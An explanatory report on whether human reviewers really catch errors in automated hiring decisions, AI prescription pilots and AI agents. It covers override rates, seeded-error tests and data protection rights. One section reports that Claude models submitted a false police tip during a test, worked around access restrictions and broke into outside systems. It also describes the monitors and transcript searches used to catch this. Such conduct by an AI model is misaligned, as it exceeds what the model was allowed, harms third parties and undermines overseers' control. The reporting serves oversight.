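Longer reviews of a random selection would catch slightly fewer mistakes than the current arrangement, which catches 80. If reviewers caught 80% of the mistakes in the 900 files they reviewed, those files would have to contain more than 100 of the 200 wrong rejections for longer reviews to do better. If the extra time raised the catch rate only to 60%, the files would have to contain more than 133. The benefit therefore depends on a selection rule that can find the tool's mistakes, which the employer doesn't yet have.

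Even with a good rule, 1,100 people would receive a rejection that nobody had checked, and 50 of those would be wrong. Spending 20 minutes on each of the 2,000 files would take about 667 hours a month and require five reviewers instead of two.

The employer could instead spend less time on simple cases and still have a person examine every rejection. Suppose 600 of the recommended rejections depend on one fact that is easy to check, such as the lack of a licence that the law requires for the job. The reviewers could divide their month like this:

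| Task | Files | Minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check whether the licence is missing | 600 | 2 | 1,200 |
| Full review, with the recommendation hidden at first | 1,900 | 8 | 15,200 |
| Second reading of doubtful cases | 80 | 20 | 1,600 |
| **Total** | | | **18,000** |

The 1,900 files are those of the other 1,400 applicants the tool recommended rejecting and the 500 it would send forward. The two groups are mixed, so a reviewer can't infer the tool's recommendation from receiving a file. The reviewer reads the file, records a decision with one sentence of evidence from the file, and only then sees the tool's recommendation and the lines of the CV behind it. The reviewer then makes a final decision to confirm or change the result, and must give a one-sentence reason either way. If the reviewer is still unsure, the other reviewer reads the file without seeing the recommendation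 or the first decision.

This plan has drawbacks. It leaves no spare minute in a full review, and a 2-minute check might miss a foreign licence that the law treats as equivalent, so reviewers should send the file to full review if they have any doubt about a licence. Managers would also have to change how they treat the reviewers. A target for cases closed would undo most of the benefit, as it did in Robodebt, and so would a supervisor who questions only the overrides.

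The employer can't tell from the timetable whether the new review would catch more than 80 wrong rejections. Before relying on the review, the employer should test it on past applications for which a careful panel has established the right answers. If the reviewers still miss most of the tool's mistakes, the employer needs a better tool or more reviewers, and it should not call the review a safeguard until it has one or the other.

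## Testing whether reviewers catch errors

The hypothetical employer's new timetable gives reviewers eight minutes for most files, but nobody knows how many of the tool's mistakes they correct. The override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change, shows how often reviewers disagree with the tool, but not whether they are right to disagree. Many managers would start with it because the software already records it.

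### Two teams with the same override rate

Suppose two teams are each given the same 2,000 recommended rejections, of which 200 are wrong. Team A reads the files and reverses 60 of the wrong rejections and 36 of the 1,800 sound ones. Team B reads nothing and reverses 96 rejections at random. About a tenth of Team B's reversals correct a mistake, because a tenth of the rejections are wrong.

| | Team A | Team B |
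|---|---|---|
| Rejections reversed | 96 | 96 |
| Override rate | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Wrong rejections corrected | 60 | About 10 |
| Catch rate | 30% | About 5% |
| Sound rejections reversed | 36 | About 86 |
| Mistakes left after review | 176 | About 276 |

The catch rate is the share of the system's wrong outputs that reviewers correct. Without review there would be 200 mistakes, so Team A improves the result slightly and Team B makes it worse. A manager who saw only the 4.8% could not tell the two teams apart.

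A very high override rate is also ambiguous. According to DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), a law firm's analysis, it can mean a badly calibrated system, a task too complex for the system, poor training or a confusing screen.

The override rate is more useful once the organisation knows how often the system errs. Team A reversed 96 rejections when 200 were wrong, so it missed at least 104 mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI that writes and tests software, concludes that an operator who never overrides a machine with a non-zero error rate is not reviewing. That is too strong when few errors are expected. Someone who checks 100 outputs from a system with a 1% error rate has a 37% chance of seeing no errors.

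### Measures to read together

A team can raise its catch rate simply by reversing more, so the catch rate needs the rate of wrongful reversals beside it. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task, in which a person looks for cues that something is wrong. Signal detection theory combines the two rates into a measure of how well someone tells wrong outputs from right ones:

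d′ = z(catch rate) − z(wrongful reversal rate)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Team A caught 30% of the wrong rejections and reversed 2% of the sound ones, so its d′ is −0.52 − (−2.05), or about 1.5. Team B reversed both kinds at the same rate, so its d′ is 0. On this model, Team A could double its catch rate to 60% by overturning rejections more readily, without getting better at judging files. It would then also reverse about 180 sound rejections instead of 36.

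**Time per case.** *Builder, Defender, Breaker* compares the median review time with the time available for the decision, and tracks the length of the queue. It also helps to know what reviewers spent the time on. For *Counting the Bandages* (2026), researchers planted wrong figures in short financial drafts of nine figures each and had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, check them. The model caught a third of the errors when it could look up only one line of the companies' accounts, and all of them when it could look up nine. The experiment didn't test people, but a person who never opens the relevant page can't catch an error there either, except by luck. The employer should therefore log which parts of a file a reviewer opened, as well as how long the file stayed on the screen.

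**Agreement between reviewers.** The employer can have both reviewers assess the same 50 files separately. If they often disagree, the job criteria may be unclear, or one of them may be missing things. If they nearly always agree, they may both be judging well or both be following the tool, so the employer needs to compare their answers with a panel's.

Reviewers should also judge some files without seeing the tool's recommendation. If they judge the same files with and without the tool, the employer should leave at least two weeks between the two rounds, as Rosbach and colleagues did. Suppose reviewers judge 70% of a set of files correctly alone but only 30% when the tool gives a wrong recommendation. The recommendation is misleading them, and the employer should change when or how they see it. If they get only 30% right both times, hiding the recommendation won't help, and they probably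 need training or better information.

**Differences between groups.** The ICO expects employers that automate recruitment decisions to test regularly and review bias every month, according to Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment*. The employer should compare catch rates between groups of applicants, because reviewers can override decisions equally often for two groups but miss more errors in one of them. A sensitive test is to give different reviewers two versions of one file that differ only in the applicant's name, switching which reviewer gets which name from file to file.

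Reviewers' confidence is a poor measure of whether they catch errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people supervised an AI that wrote code. They felt confident while missing defects that caused no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a specific fault. In Rosbach and colleagues' study, pathologists also relied more on the AI when they felt more confident in their AI-aided estimates.

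### How to seed errors

The employer needs recommendations that it already knows are wrong. It can create them with seeded errors, which are cases with a known wrong output that the organisation places among real ones. This is much quicker than having a panel read real files until it finds enough mistakes. With one mistake in every ten recommended rejections, the panel would have to read about 3,200 files to find 320.

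The best source of test cases is the tool's own past mistakes. A panel reads old applications without seeing the tool's recommendations, and the employer keeps those where the panel members agreed with each other and the tool was wrong. The employer can then construct cases for errors that it knows happen but has few examples of, such as the tool missing a job on the second page, misreading a foreign qualification, or failing to flag a request for a disability adjustment.

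The share of errors reviewers catch depends strongly on the mix of errors in the test. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, workers caught 82% of mistyped figures but only 31% of errors that required knowledge of the reporting rules. If four-fifths of the errors were mistyped figures and the rest were rule errors, the same workers would catch about 72% overall. With the proportions reversed, they would catch about 41%. The employer should match the mix to the tool's real mistakes and report the catch rate for each kind, since planting easy errors can inflate a single overall figure.

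Reviewers must not be able to recognise the test files. The employer should give the files current dates, the usual format and an ordinary place in the queue, and should spread them over the month. Only the person who runs the test should know which files are tests. Some should contain sound recommendations, because otherwise a reviewer who notices something odd about a test file will know to overturn the recommendation. Reviewers talk to each other, so the employer should stop using a file once both reviewers have seen it.

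The test must not harm anyone. The employer should use invented applicants, or old files with the names and identifying details changed, and never plant an error in a live application. Contact details should lead to a mailbox the tester controls. The software should remove each test file after the reviewer's final decision, before it can trigger an email, take an interview place from a real applicant or distort the hiring statistics. The employer should rehearse this removal before the first test.

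The ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit guidance, suggests a different test, which it calls mystery shopping: the organisation gives deliberately misleading information to a reviewer who disagrees with the AI. This could show whether reviewers who have found a mistake will stand by their judgement under pressure, which an ordinary seeded error doesn't test.

An organisation that sends only some cases to reviewers should plant errors before it selects those cases. In the earlier example, the selection rule passed on 150 of the 200 wrong rejections. Reviewers caught 80% of the mistakes they saw, but the whole process caught only 120 of 200, or 60%. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a similar end-to-end measure for leading AI companies, where automated monitors check most of the AI systems' work and pass doubtful items to people. The measure would count the planted flaws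 that both the monitors and the staff missed. According to the proposal, no company has yet run or published a comparable test of its human reviewers.

### How many seeded errors are enough

If the reviewers catch 15 of 50 seeded errors, the catch rate is 30%, but another 50 errors might easily have produced 12 or 19 catches. The 95% Wilson confidence interval runs from about 19% to 44%. The employer can be fairly sure that its reviewers miss more than half of such errors, but it can't tell whether they catch a fifth of them or two-fifths.

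To estimate the catch rate to within a margin *e*, the employer needs approximately this many seeded errors:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ e²

Here p is the expected catch rate and e is the margin of error. With p = 0.30 and e = 0.05, n is about 320. Halving e quadruples n.

Reviewing 320 seeded errors at 8 minutes each takes about 43 hours. The employer could plant 40 a month for eight months, which would take a little over five of its reviewers' 300 hours each month. It would then know the two reviewers' average catch rate to within 5 points, but each reviewer's own rate only to within about 7. If it compared two groups of applicants, with 160 seeded errors in each, the difference between their catch rates would have a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so the test could easily miss a gap of 5 points.

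A smaller test is often enough for a first decision. Reviewers who overturned 4.8% of cases at random would on average catch only two or three of 50 seeded errors, and would almost never catch 15. Fifty cases would therefore be enough to distinguish Team A from Team B, and to tell whether a review that the employer calls a safeguard catches, say, 80% of errors or far fewer.

### What the EDPS's checklist can prove

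In May 2026 the European Data Protection Supervisor published its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, a self-assessment list for EU institutions that covers many of these tests. It is not a formal compliance test, and other organisations may use it as they like. Some of its items can show that a review works, but others can be complete and up to date even when nobody reads the files, as the employer's policy and training records could have been in June.

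| Item | Record that would reveal a poor review | Record that would not |
|---|---|---|
| Decision logs | The evidence opened, the first and final decisions, and the reason | The time of a click |
| Sampling of past decisions | A fresh decision by someone who can't see the original | A check that every form is complete |
| Anomaly injection, including seeded errors | How many errors reviewers caught, and how quickly | A note that a test took place |
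| Workload limits | Cases handled per shift, with catch rates early and late | A quota in the policy |
| Tests without the system | Accuracy on unaided files, compared over time | Attendance at a refresher course |
| Power to stop the system | Real halts, or a timed drill | A sentence in the job description |

Most of the other items depend on logs. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests what AI companies should record about each piece of research work an AI produces, and the list transfers easily to hiring. It includes whether a person reviewed the output and how, how much AI assisted that person, what defects were found, when, and how serious they were. The timing is especially useful to the employer because it shows whether reviewers caught an error before the rejection email went out or missed it until an applicant complained.

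The ICO proposed a similar use of monitoring in 2019. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), it wanted regular reports to flag reviewers who routinely agree with a system and can't show that they really assessed its outputs.

The EDPS gives a 10% sample as an example and wants it to include both positive and negative outcomes. Negative outcomes are essential in hiring, where the ICO found managers weighing up successful candidates but rubber-stamping rejections. A 10% sample of the employer's 2,500 applications would contain about 200 recommended rejections, about 20 of them wrong. That gives a usable estimate of the tool's error rate, with an interval from about 7% to 15%. The estimate of the reviewers' catch rate would be much less precise. If they had corrected 6 of the 20 errors, the interval would run from about 15% to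 52%. Seeded errors provide more cases for judging the reviewers, but the sample is still needed to include mistakes that nobody thought to plant.

The EDPS also wants operators to have "stop-the-line" authority, so they can halt the whole system without fear of reprisal if they suspect a systemic fault. An employer could test this by planting ten files in which the tool has plainly attached the wrong CV to the applicant, then checking whether a reviewer corrects them one by one or reports a fault and stops the run. If a reviewer notices the pattern but doesn't know whom to call, the procedure has a weakness.

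Workload limits, training and clear roles make good review more likely, and records of them help to show who was responsible for what. But an organisation that has only those records still doesn't know how many errors its staff catch. Performance targets also need care. The EDPS lists error detection rate and override frequency as possible indicators, but a reviewer could meet an override target by reversing cases at random, as Team B did.

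Good results on all these tests would not justify keeping a bad tool. The EDPS warns that if a system needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm, its design is deficient, and the organisation should deal with the risks before putting it into production. DLA Piper likewise says that oversight should not become a "permanent workaround" for an unsuitable system. The EDPS sets no threshold for "frequent", but a tool that wrongly recommends rejecting 200 people a month seems to qualify. The employer should try to reduce these mistakes before it spends more on catching them.

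### Reducing review in stages in Utah

After testing a system, an organisation may want people to check less of the system's work. Utah is trying this with prescriptions. In October 2026, the company Nolla Health announced a pilot in which an AI issues first prescriptions for acne to adults after a questionnaire and a face scan. The AI can prescribe only preapproved topical treatments and does not handle severe acne. The contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), lasts 12 months and requires the company to use the testing and oversight methods it proposed.

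Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it is issued. From then until the 500th patient, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician checks each one afterwards. After that, physicians check only a sample. Published accounts differ. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports daily checks in the middle stage and weekly samples in the last. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), which draws on the company's own post, reports checks at least weekly in the middle stage, then a 10% sample each month plus every case with a side effect or an escalation. It adds that two physicians independently approve each of the first 100.

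Suppose the physicians find no errors in the first 100 patients. The true error rate could still be above zero, and the highest rate reasonably compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

For 100 patients the bound is about 3%. If 3% of prescriptions were wrong, there would still be a 5% chance of finding no wrong ones among 100. For 500 patients the bound is about 0.6%, or 6 wrong prescriptions per 1,000. That error rate may be acceptable for acne cream but far too high for a drug that can kill.

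Both bounds hold only if the physicians recognise every error. If they recognised only 30%, finding no errors in 500 patients would be compatible with a true error rate of about 2%, and finding none in 100 patients with a rate of about 10%. If each of the two physicians caught 30% independently, together they would catch 51%, though fewer if they tended to overlook the same errors. Prescriptions seeded with deliberate errors would show how far the company can trust the physicians' approval before relying on it to reduce review.

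According to ABC News, the company must reach 95% agreement with physicians, have no serious adverse events and get the state's written approval before it moves to the next stage. Agreement is a weak test by itself because physicians who approved everything would agree 100% of the time. The rate is also imprecise with only 100 patients, since 95 agreements are compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from 89% to 98%. Serious reactions to acne creams are presumably rare, so seeing none among 100 patients is weak evidence of safety. The state's approval is a stronger check if officials examine individual disagreements before giving it.

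Early results from another Utah pilot show how agreement rates can make a system look better than it is. Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals it recommended in the first five months. A second physician then reviewed the cases in which the first had asked for more information, and in 97% of all cases at least one of them found the renewal appropriate. The second physician therefore agreed with the AI in about two-thirds of the disputed cases. But nobody rechecked the other 91%, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate, not reveal errors that the AI and the first physician had both missed. The data also came from the company's own physicians, although the state has begun an independent review.

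Doctronic's stages were larger. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes real-time checks for the first 250 patients and retrospective checks for the next 1,000. If physicians were certain to catch any error and had found none in all 1,250 cases, the upper bound on the error rate would have been about 0.24%. However, Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check only 10% of cases in its second phase, so the same number of patients would support a much weaker conclusion.

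Sampling can also miss a new problem. If a system issues 1,000 prescriptions in a month and 10 are wrong, a 10% sample has about a 35% chance of including none of the 10. It is therefore important to return to full review when something changes. 500 correct prescriptions from one version of the system are limited evidence about the next, and the EDPS recommends reassessing the oversight procedure whenever the system is updated.

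### Cost, surveillance and staff who expect tests

Reviewing seeded errors takes much less time than preparing them. If three panel members spend 20 minutes each on 320 files, the employer needs 320 hours before the first test, more than its reviewers work in a month. A 10% sample at 20 minutes a file adds about 83 hours every month. Few small employers would have time for both, but they could start with 50 seeded errors, which would take the panel 50 hours. Providers could also prepare test files for all their customers, though each customer would have to check that the files match its own jobs and that the provider hadn't left out the tool's worst mistakes.

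Testing can also save money, because it shows how much review a system needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an evaluation of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. People had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's for both to reach 76% reliability. A buyer who compared only the systems' accuracy would have missed a large difference in staff costs.

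Staff may reasonably object to secret tests. A manager could use a catch rate to discipline a reviewer who had too little time to do the job. Discipline based on a small test would also be unfair, because if one reviewer catches 5 of 25 seeded errors and a colleague catches 10, chance could easily account for the gap. The employer should tell reviewers in advance that tests take place, explain what it will do with the results, and report them for the team unless there is enough data to judge individuals. The EDPS's principle that failures should lead to "systemic reviews, not scapegoating" applies here. Punishing missed errors would also encourage reviewers to protect themselves by overturning more rejections that were sound.

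Reviewers who know about the tests may change how they work, so the results may not reflect their usual performance. If any file could be a test at any time, this is partly a benefit, because real applicants also get the extra attention. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends seeded faults to keep people in the habit of checking. The EDPS also treats planted anomalies as an aid to vigilance, but only where they don't impair reviewers' performance or affect individuals. If a test is announced and lasts only a week, applicants get the extra attention only for that week, and the employer's estimate of how many errors reviewers catch is probably too high for the rest of the year.

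A worse problem arises if reviewers learn to recognise the planted files and are careful only with those. The employer can check for this by asking reviewers after a test to guess which files were planted, and by comparing the time they spent on planted and real files. It can also compare the catch rate for planted errors with the rate for real errors of the same kinds in its monthly samples. If reviewers catch 60% of the planted errors but only 30% of comparable real ones over several months, the employer should assume a 30% catch rate in its planning and find out how reviewers recognised the planted files.

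## Overseeing AI agents that take many actions

The invented employer's screening tool produces one recommendation per applicant, which a reviewer confirms or changes. An AI agent plans its own steps and carries them out with tools such as a web browser, an email account or a company database. Suppose the employer buys an agent to deal with applicants who pass screening. It reads their files, asks them for missing documents, sends reminders, books interviews and updates their records. Before taking each step, it asks a member of staff to approve or refuse it.

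### Four approvals and a lost application

One day the agent misreads a letter in an applicant's email address on a scanned CV. It asks to email her for proof of her right to work in the country, and the member of staff approves. The message goes to a stranger, who ignores it. A week later the agent asks to send a reminder, then to record that she has not replied, then to close her application as withdrawn. Each request makes sense given the one before, so the member of staff approves them all. The agent also writes the daily summary, which lists one withdrawal.

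She has lost her chance at the job, although nobody at the firm meant to reject her. If the member of staff approved the closure without considering whether it was appropriate, the closure is probably a solely automated decision under the ICO's test, despite the four approvals. The employer would then owe her information and a way to contest the result, but it doesn't know that it has made a decision about her.

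A chain of steps also gives mistakes more chances to occur. If each step has a probability *p* of going wrong, independently of the others, the chance that a task of *n* steps contains no mistake is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If an AI agent has a 1% error rate at each step and its errors are independent, the chance that it completes 12 steps for an applicant without a mistake is about 89%, so roughly one applicant in nine is affected by a mistake. With 50 steps, the chance falls to about 61%. Many such mistakes are harmless, and an agent may correct some itself, but a 1% error rate is less reassuring for a long task than for a single output.

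### The arithmetic of approval

Suppose the agent handles 25 applicants a day and makes 12 requests for each, or 300 in all. At 30 seconds a request, one person spends two and a half hours a day approving them. Over 20 working days that is 50 hours, a third of a reviewer's month.

Thirty seconds is enough to read a request, but probably not to open the CV and compare the address. Spending two minutes on each of the 300 daily requests would take staff ten hours. Staff who clicked "approve" on every request after three seconds would finish in 15 minutes and, if 1% of the requests were wrong, would still be right 297 times out of 300.

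Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. They point out that the approver is often also the user, who wants the task finished but has to guard against mistakes. Much of the evidence comes from users' own accounts, which show that approval fatigue happens but not how common it is.

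The employer would learn as little from the share of requests its staff approve as from the override rate in screening. To find out whether staff catch the agent's mistakes, it would have to plant errors among the requests.

### How people oversee agents in practice

Software developers were among the first to use agents heavily at work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 of them in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, about what they did before, during and after an agent's work. Before the agent started, some developers wrote detailed instructions and listed things it must never delete, while others kept the default settings. Many drafted a plan with the agent and split the work into small pieces that they could test separately.

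The developers rarely watched the agent while it worked, perhaps because small tasks finished quickly. They did most of their oversight afterwards, by reviewing the code. This was hard because they had not written the code themselves, and when they asked for a correction, they had to review everything again in case the agent had changed something else. How carefully they looked depended on what was at stake. One developer working on a larger system approved "every single line", while another let the agent "just run wild" on prototypes.

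The developers also took shortcuts, treating passing tests as proof that the code was correct and the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done. An agent can depart from its plan, and even when it follows the plan exactly, the plan may not reveal a mistake. For example, the employer's agent planned to contact the applicant and close her file if she did not reply, and it followed that plan.

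These interviews are good evidence of how experienced people work with agents, but they don't show how many errors those people missed. Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Agents have also improved since 2025. Dhanorkar and her colleagues expect less experienced people to find oversight harder.

Showing people more of an agent's reasoning may not improve their oversight much. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, a 2026 interview study of how software practitioners decide what to let agents do, several participants skipped the reasoning because it was too long or took too much attention. They looked more closely when a task was risky or complex, and their scrutiny also varied with trust and time pressure.

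In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four strategies with 48 participants who supervised agents on live websites. The strategies differed in how the person and the agent divided the work and in how closely the person stayed involved. Agents took problematic actions less often under plan-based strategies, but these strategies did not make people correspondingly better at stopping such actions once they appeared on the screen. Whether people intervened depended partly on whether they recognised that they needed to make a judgement.

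The study was small, but its result fits the employer's case. The staff member had full authority to refuse the closure but saw no sign that this request differed from the other 299 that day. A better request would have shown the scanned CV beside the address the agent had used.

Mitchell and her colleagues are more pessimistic. They apply Bainbridge's argument about automated plants to AI agents, and expect people to become worse at noticing mistakes the longer they oversee an agent. Developers also train models on human feedback, so careless approvals could reinforce the behaviour staff should have refused. Mitchell and her colleagues want developers to add deliberate pauses at important moments, and employers to rotate staff, teach them to recognise fatigue and keep up their skills.

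Mitchell and her colleagues wrote a position paper, and it relies partly on Dhanorkar's interview study, with which it shares an author. The evidence that automation erodes skill is also mixed, as the Polish and Norwegian colonoscopy studies showed. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites studies of several systems in which people and agents working together outperformed fully autonomous agents, so people do still contribute something. The practical recommendations are sensible even if the decline is slower than Mitchell and her colleagues fear.

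### Approving fewer steps and setting limits

Requiring a person to approve every step keeps them involved, but spreads their attention evenly across important and trivial requests. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends matching oversight to the stakes. Logging and a later check may be enough for low-risk browsing, whereas high-impact actions generally need a preview, a confirmation or explicit approval. The paper calls on developers to assign an oversight level to each kind of sensitive action, including payments, deletions, permission changes and messages to outsiders.

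Suppose that 3 of the employer's 12 requests per applicant involve sending something outside the firm or changing the applicant's status. If staff approved only these, they would have 75 requests a day instead of 300, and could spend two minutes on each in the same two and a half hours.

This arrangement can miss a mistake made in a minor step. Reading an address from a CV needs no approval, yet a mistake there led to the closure. By the time the agent asks to close the file, its records contain two messages and no reply, so the request looks well supported. The two minutes help only if staff use them to check the original document.

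The employer could also set limits on the agent in advance. If the software gives the agent no way to close an application, the applicant's place no longer depends on anyone staying attentive late in the day. A written instruction is weaker because the agent may misinterpret it, and both kinds of limit cover only what their author thought of.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The model was carrying out a test in which it invented and performed example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive,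 but they did not rule out submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about this until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators. The department called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

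Anthropic disclosed the case two days later, along with others, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In some, Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, or worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Some cases involved websites of federal, state and local government agencies, all of which the company notified. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. In most, Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The company has cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

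The false tip apparently did no harm, but that was partly luck. If it had reached a detective in July, the police could have spent weeks on a false lead or contacted the victim's family about it. The police had the tip in their records throughout but could not tell that an AI model had written it. Only Anthropic's records could show this, so the police depended on the company to keep and search those records and report what it found.

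The job applicant depends on the employer in the same way. She never received an email, so she doesn't know there is anything to complain about. If someone finds the misread address in the log after two days, the employer can write again and book an interview, but after 81 days the job is probably gone.

### Reviewing records and monitoring by another model

Logs of an agent's actions are useful only if someone searches them, and a search can miss incidents. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three more serious incidents, in which Claude models had broken into outside organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts of what the models did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff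 came across these in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator, and found a fourth incident in them, from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and no others as severe. One person working 150 hours a month would need about 85 years to read 9.2 million transcripts at one minute each. But a model may share the blind spots of the models it checks if they are from the same family, so people should read a sample of the transcripts it passes as harmless.

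A model can also monitor an agent while it works, so that an action can be stopped rather than discovered later. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier (a model that sorts actions into categories) that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. If it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A false tip sent during a task that was meant to use the internet would not obviously fit either category.

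Suppose the employer adds a monitor that flags 90% of wrong requests and 5% of sound ones. Of 6,000 requests a month, 60 are wrong. The monitor flags 54 of these and 297 sound requests, so staff get about 18 alerts a day, and only 15% of the alerts are correct. At two minutes each, the alerts take about 35 minutes a day to check. If staff recognise 80% of the wrong requests they see, they stop about 43 of the 60. The monitor misses six, and staff approve the other 11, perhaps because most alerts are false.

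| Arrangement | Daily work for staff | What it misses | Would it help the applicant with the misread address? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every step | 2.5 hours at 30 seconds a request | Mistakes that no single request reveals, and more as staff tire | Only if the approver opens her CV |
| Approval of costly or irreversible steps | 2.5 hours at 2 minutes a request | Mistakes in cheap early steps | Yes, if the request shows the CV beside the address |
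| Limits set in advance | Little, once they are in place | Situations that nobody foresaw | Her file stays open, but she still gets no email |
| Review of records afterwards | Depends on the sample | Records outside the search, and harm already done | Yes, if someone finds the mistake before the interviews end |
| Monitoring by another model | About 35 minutes in the example | Problems it does not recognise, and real alerts that staff dismiss | Only if it compares the address with the CV |

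These arrangements fail in different ways, so the employer should combine them. It could prevent the agent from closing applications, have staff view the source document when approving messages to applicants, run a monitor over the other steps and check a sample of files every week. Staff would also tire less if they had to approve only the messages.

The weekly check matters because agents work quickly. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) studied oversight of agents in a computational biology laboratory. They identified four components of effective oversight, which the Social Science Research Council lists as knowing what the system can and cannot do, seeing its actions, controlling its behaviour, and intervening in time. The first three resemble the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set out for human oversight generally. Timely intervention is more pressing with agents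 because a small mistake can spread through several systems before anyone looks.

### What the ICO expects and what it asked

An organisation can't excuse a breach of data protection law by saying that an agent chose the action. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) quotes Richard Nevinson of the ICO as saying that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance." The ICO considers compliance a minimum for everyone who develops or deploys an agent. An employer whose agent closes an application therefore has to answer for it as if a member of staff had closed it.

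The ICO has been less specific about how to comply. On 8 October 2026 it opened a call for evidence on agents, which closed on 20 November. Rijo (2026) counts 30 requests under six themes in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*. Eight are about transparency, the most of any theme, including how organisations use summaries and audit trails to show what an agent did and with whose data. On security, the ICO asked about logs that identify which agent took each action and reveal any tampering. It also asked how logging can support lawful decisions that an agent reaches in several stages, and what developers should tell deployers so that they can establish who is responsible for the data.

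Two further themes were fairness and the legal basis for using personal data, including its use to train models that direct other agents. A separate set of questions covered, among other things, whether legal uncertainty had delayed or stopped projects. The ICO acknowledged that policy alone cannot solve many of these problems, which also need technical and organisational solutions.

The answers will inform the ICO's guidance and statutory code on AI and automated decisions. *AdTech 3.0* (2026), the ICO's report on AI in online advertising, still described that guidance as forthcoming on 13 November. The employer does not need to wait for it before deciding what to record. For the applicant whose file it closed, the log should show the address on her CV, the address the agent used, who approved each of the four requests, how long each approval took and what was on the approver's screen. A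 colleague could then find the mistake in a few minutes. A log containing only the agent's summary would show that she withdrew, without the details needed to find the mistake.

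## Correcting wrong decisions and settling who is responsible

The applicant whose file the agent closed never complained, because she didn't know that the invented employer had decided anything about her. Another applicant got a rejection email in June. She asked for the reasons and learned that the screening tool had counted 14 months of relevant work, but the job required 24. The tool had missed a job on the second page of her CV, which brought her total to 30 months. She asked the employer to look again.

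### From a complaint to a correction

The employer should accept her complaint however it arrives. She may reply to the rejection email, so the staff who read that mailbox need to recognise a complaint even if it doesn't mention automated decisions or data protection. Whoever receives it should record the date, protect her file and the logs from deletion, and pause anything that would make a correction useless, such as filling the last interview place.

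Someone then compares her CV with the data the tool used and adds the missing job. If the employer sent the wrong total to anyone else, such as a recruitment agency, it should send them the correct one. Rerunning the tool on the corrected data is a useful check, but the tool may have made a second mistake about the same file.

A person therefore has to make the decision again. That person should have the authority and time to change the result, should not have made the original decision, and should read the CV and her letter before seeing the tool's recommendation. If the job is no longer available, the employer can still consider her for the next vacancy.

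She should get reasons whatever the outcome. If the reviewer accepts that the second job counts, the employer should tell her what went wrong. If the reviewer thinks the second job was irrelevant, the employer should explain why and tell her which regulator or court she can turn to.

Her complaint is also evidence about the tool. Suppose the employer searches June's 2,000 recommended rejections and finds 60 applicants whose second-page job the tool did not count. Reviewing those files at 20 minutes each takes 20 hours. If 25 of the rejections were wrong, including hers, her complaint allows the employer to correct them all. It should contact the other 24 applicants without waiting for them to complain, check earlier months for the same fault and report it to the provider.

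### The right to a second decision

Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives people at least three rights when an organisation makes a significant decision about them solely by automated means under a contract or with their consent. They can obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the automated decision instead, that law must contain suitable safeguards. The organisation normally has one month to respond to a request.

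Article 22C of the UK GDPR similarly requires the organisation to give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Since June 2026, UK organisations have also had to acknowledge data protection complaints within 30 days.

Both articles apply only when a decision is solely automated. An applicant whose file a reviewer really considered can still have incorrect personal data corrected, but data protection law does not entitle her to a second decision.

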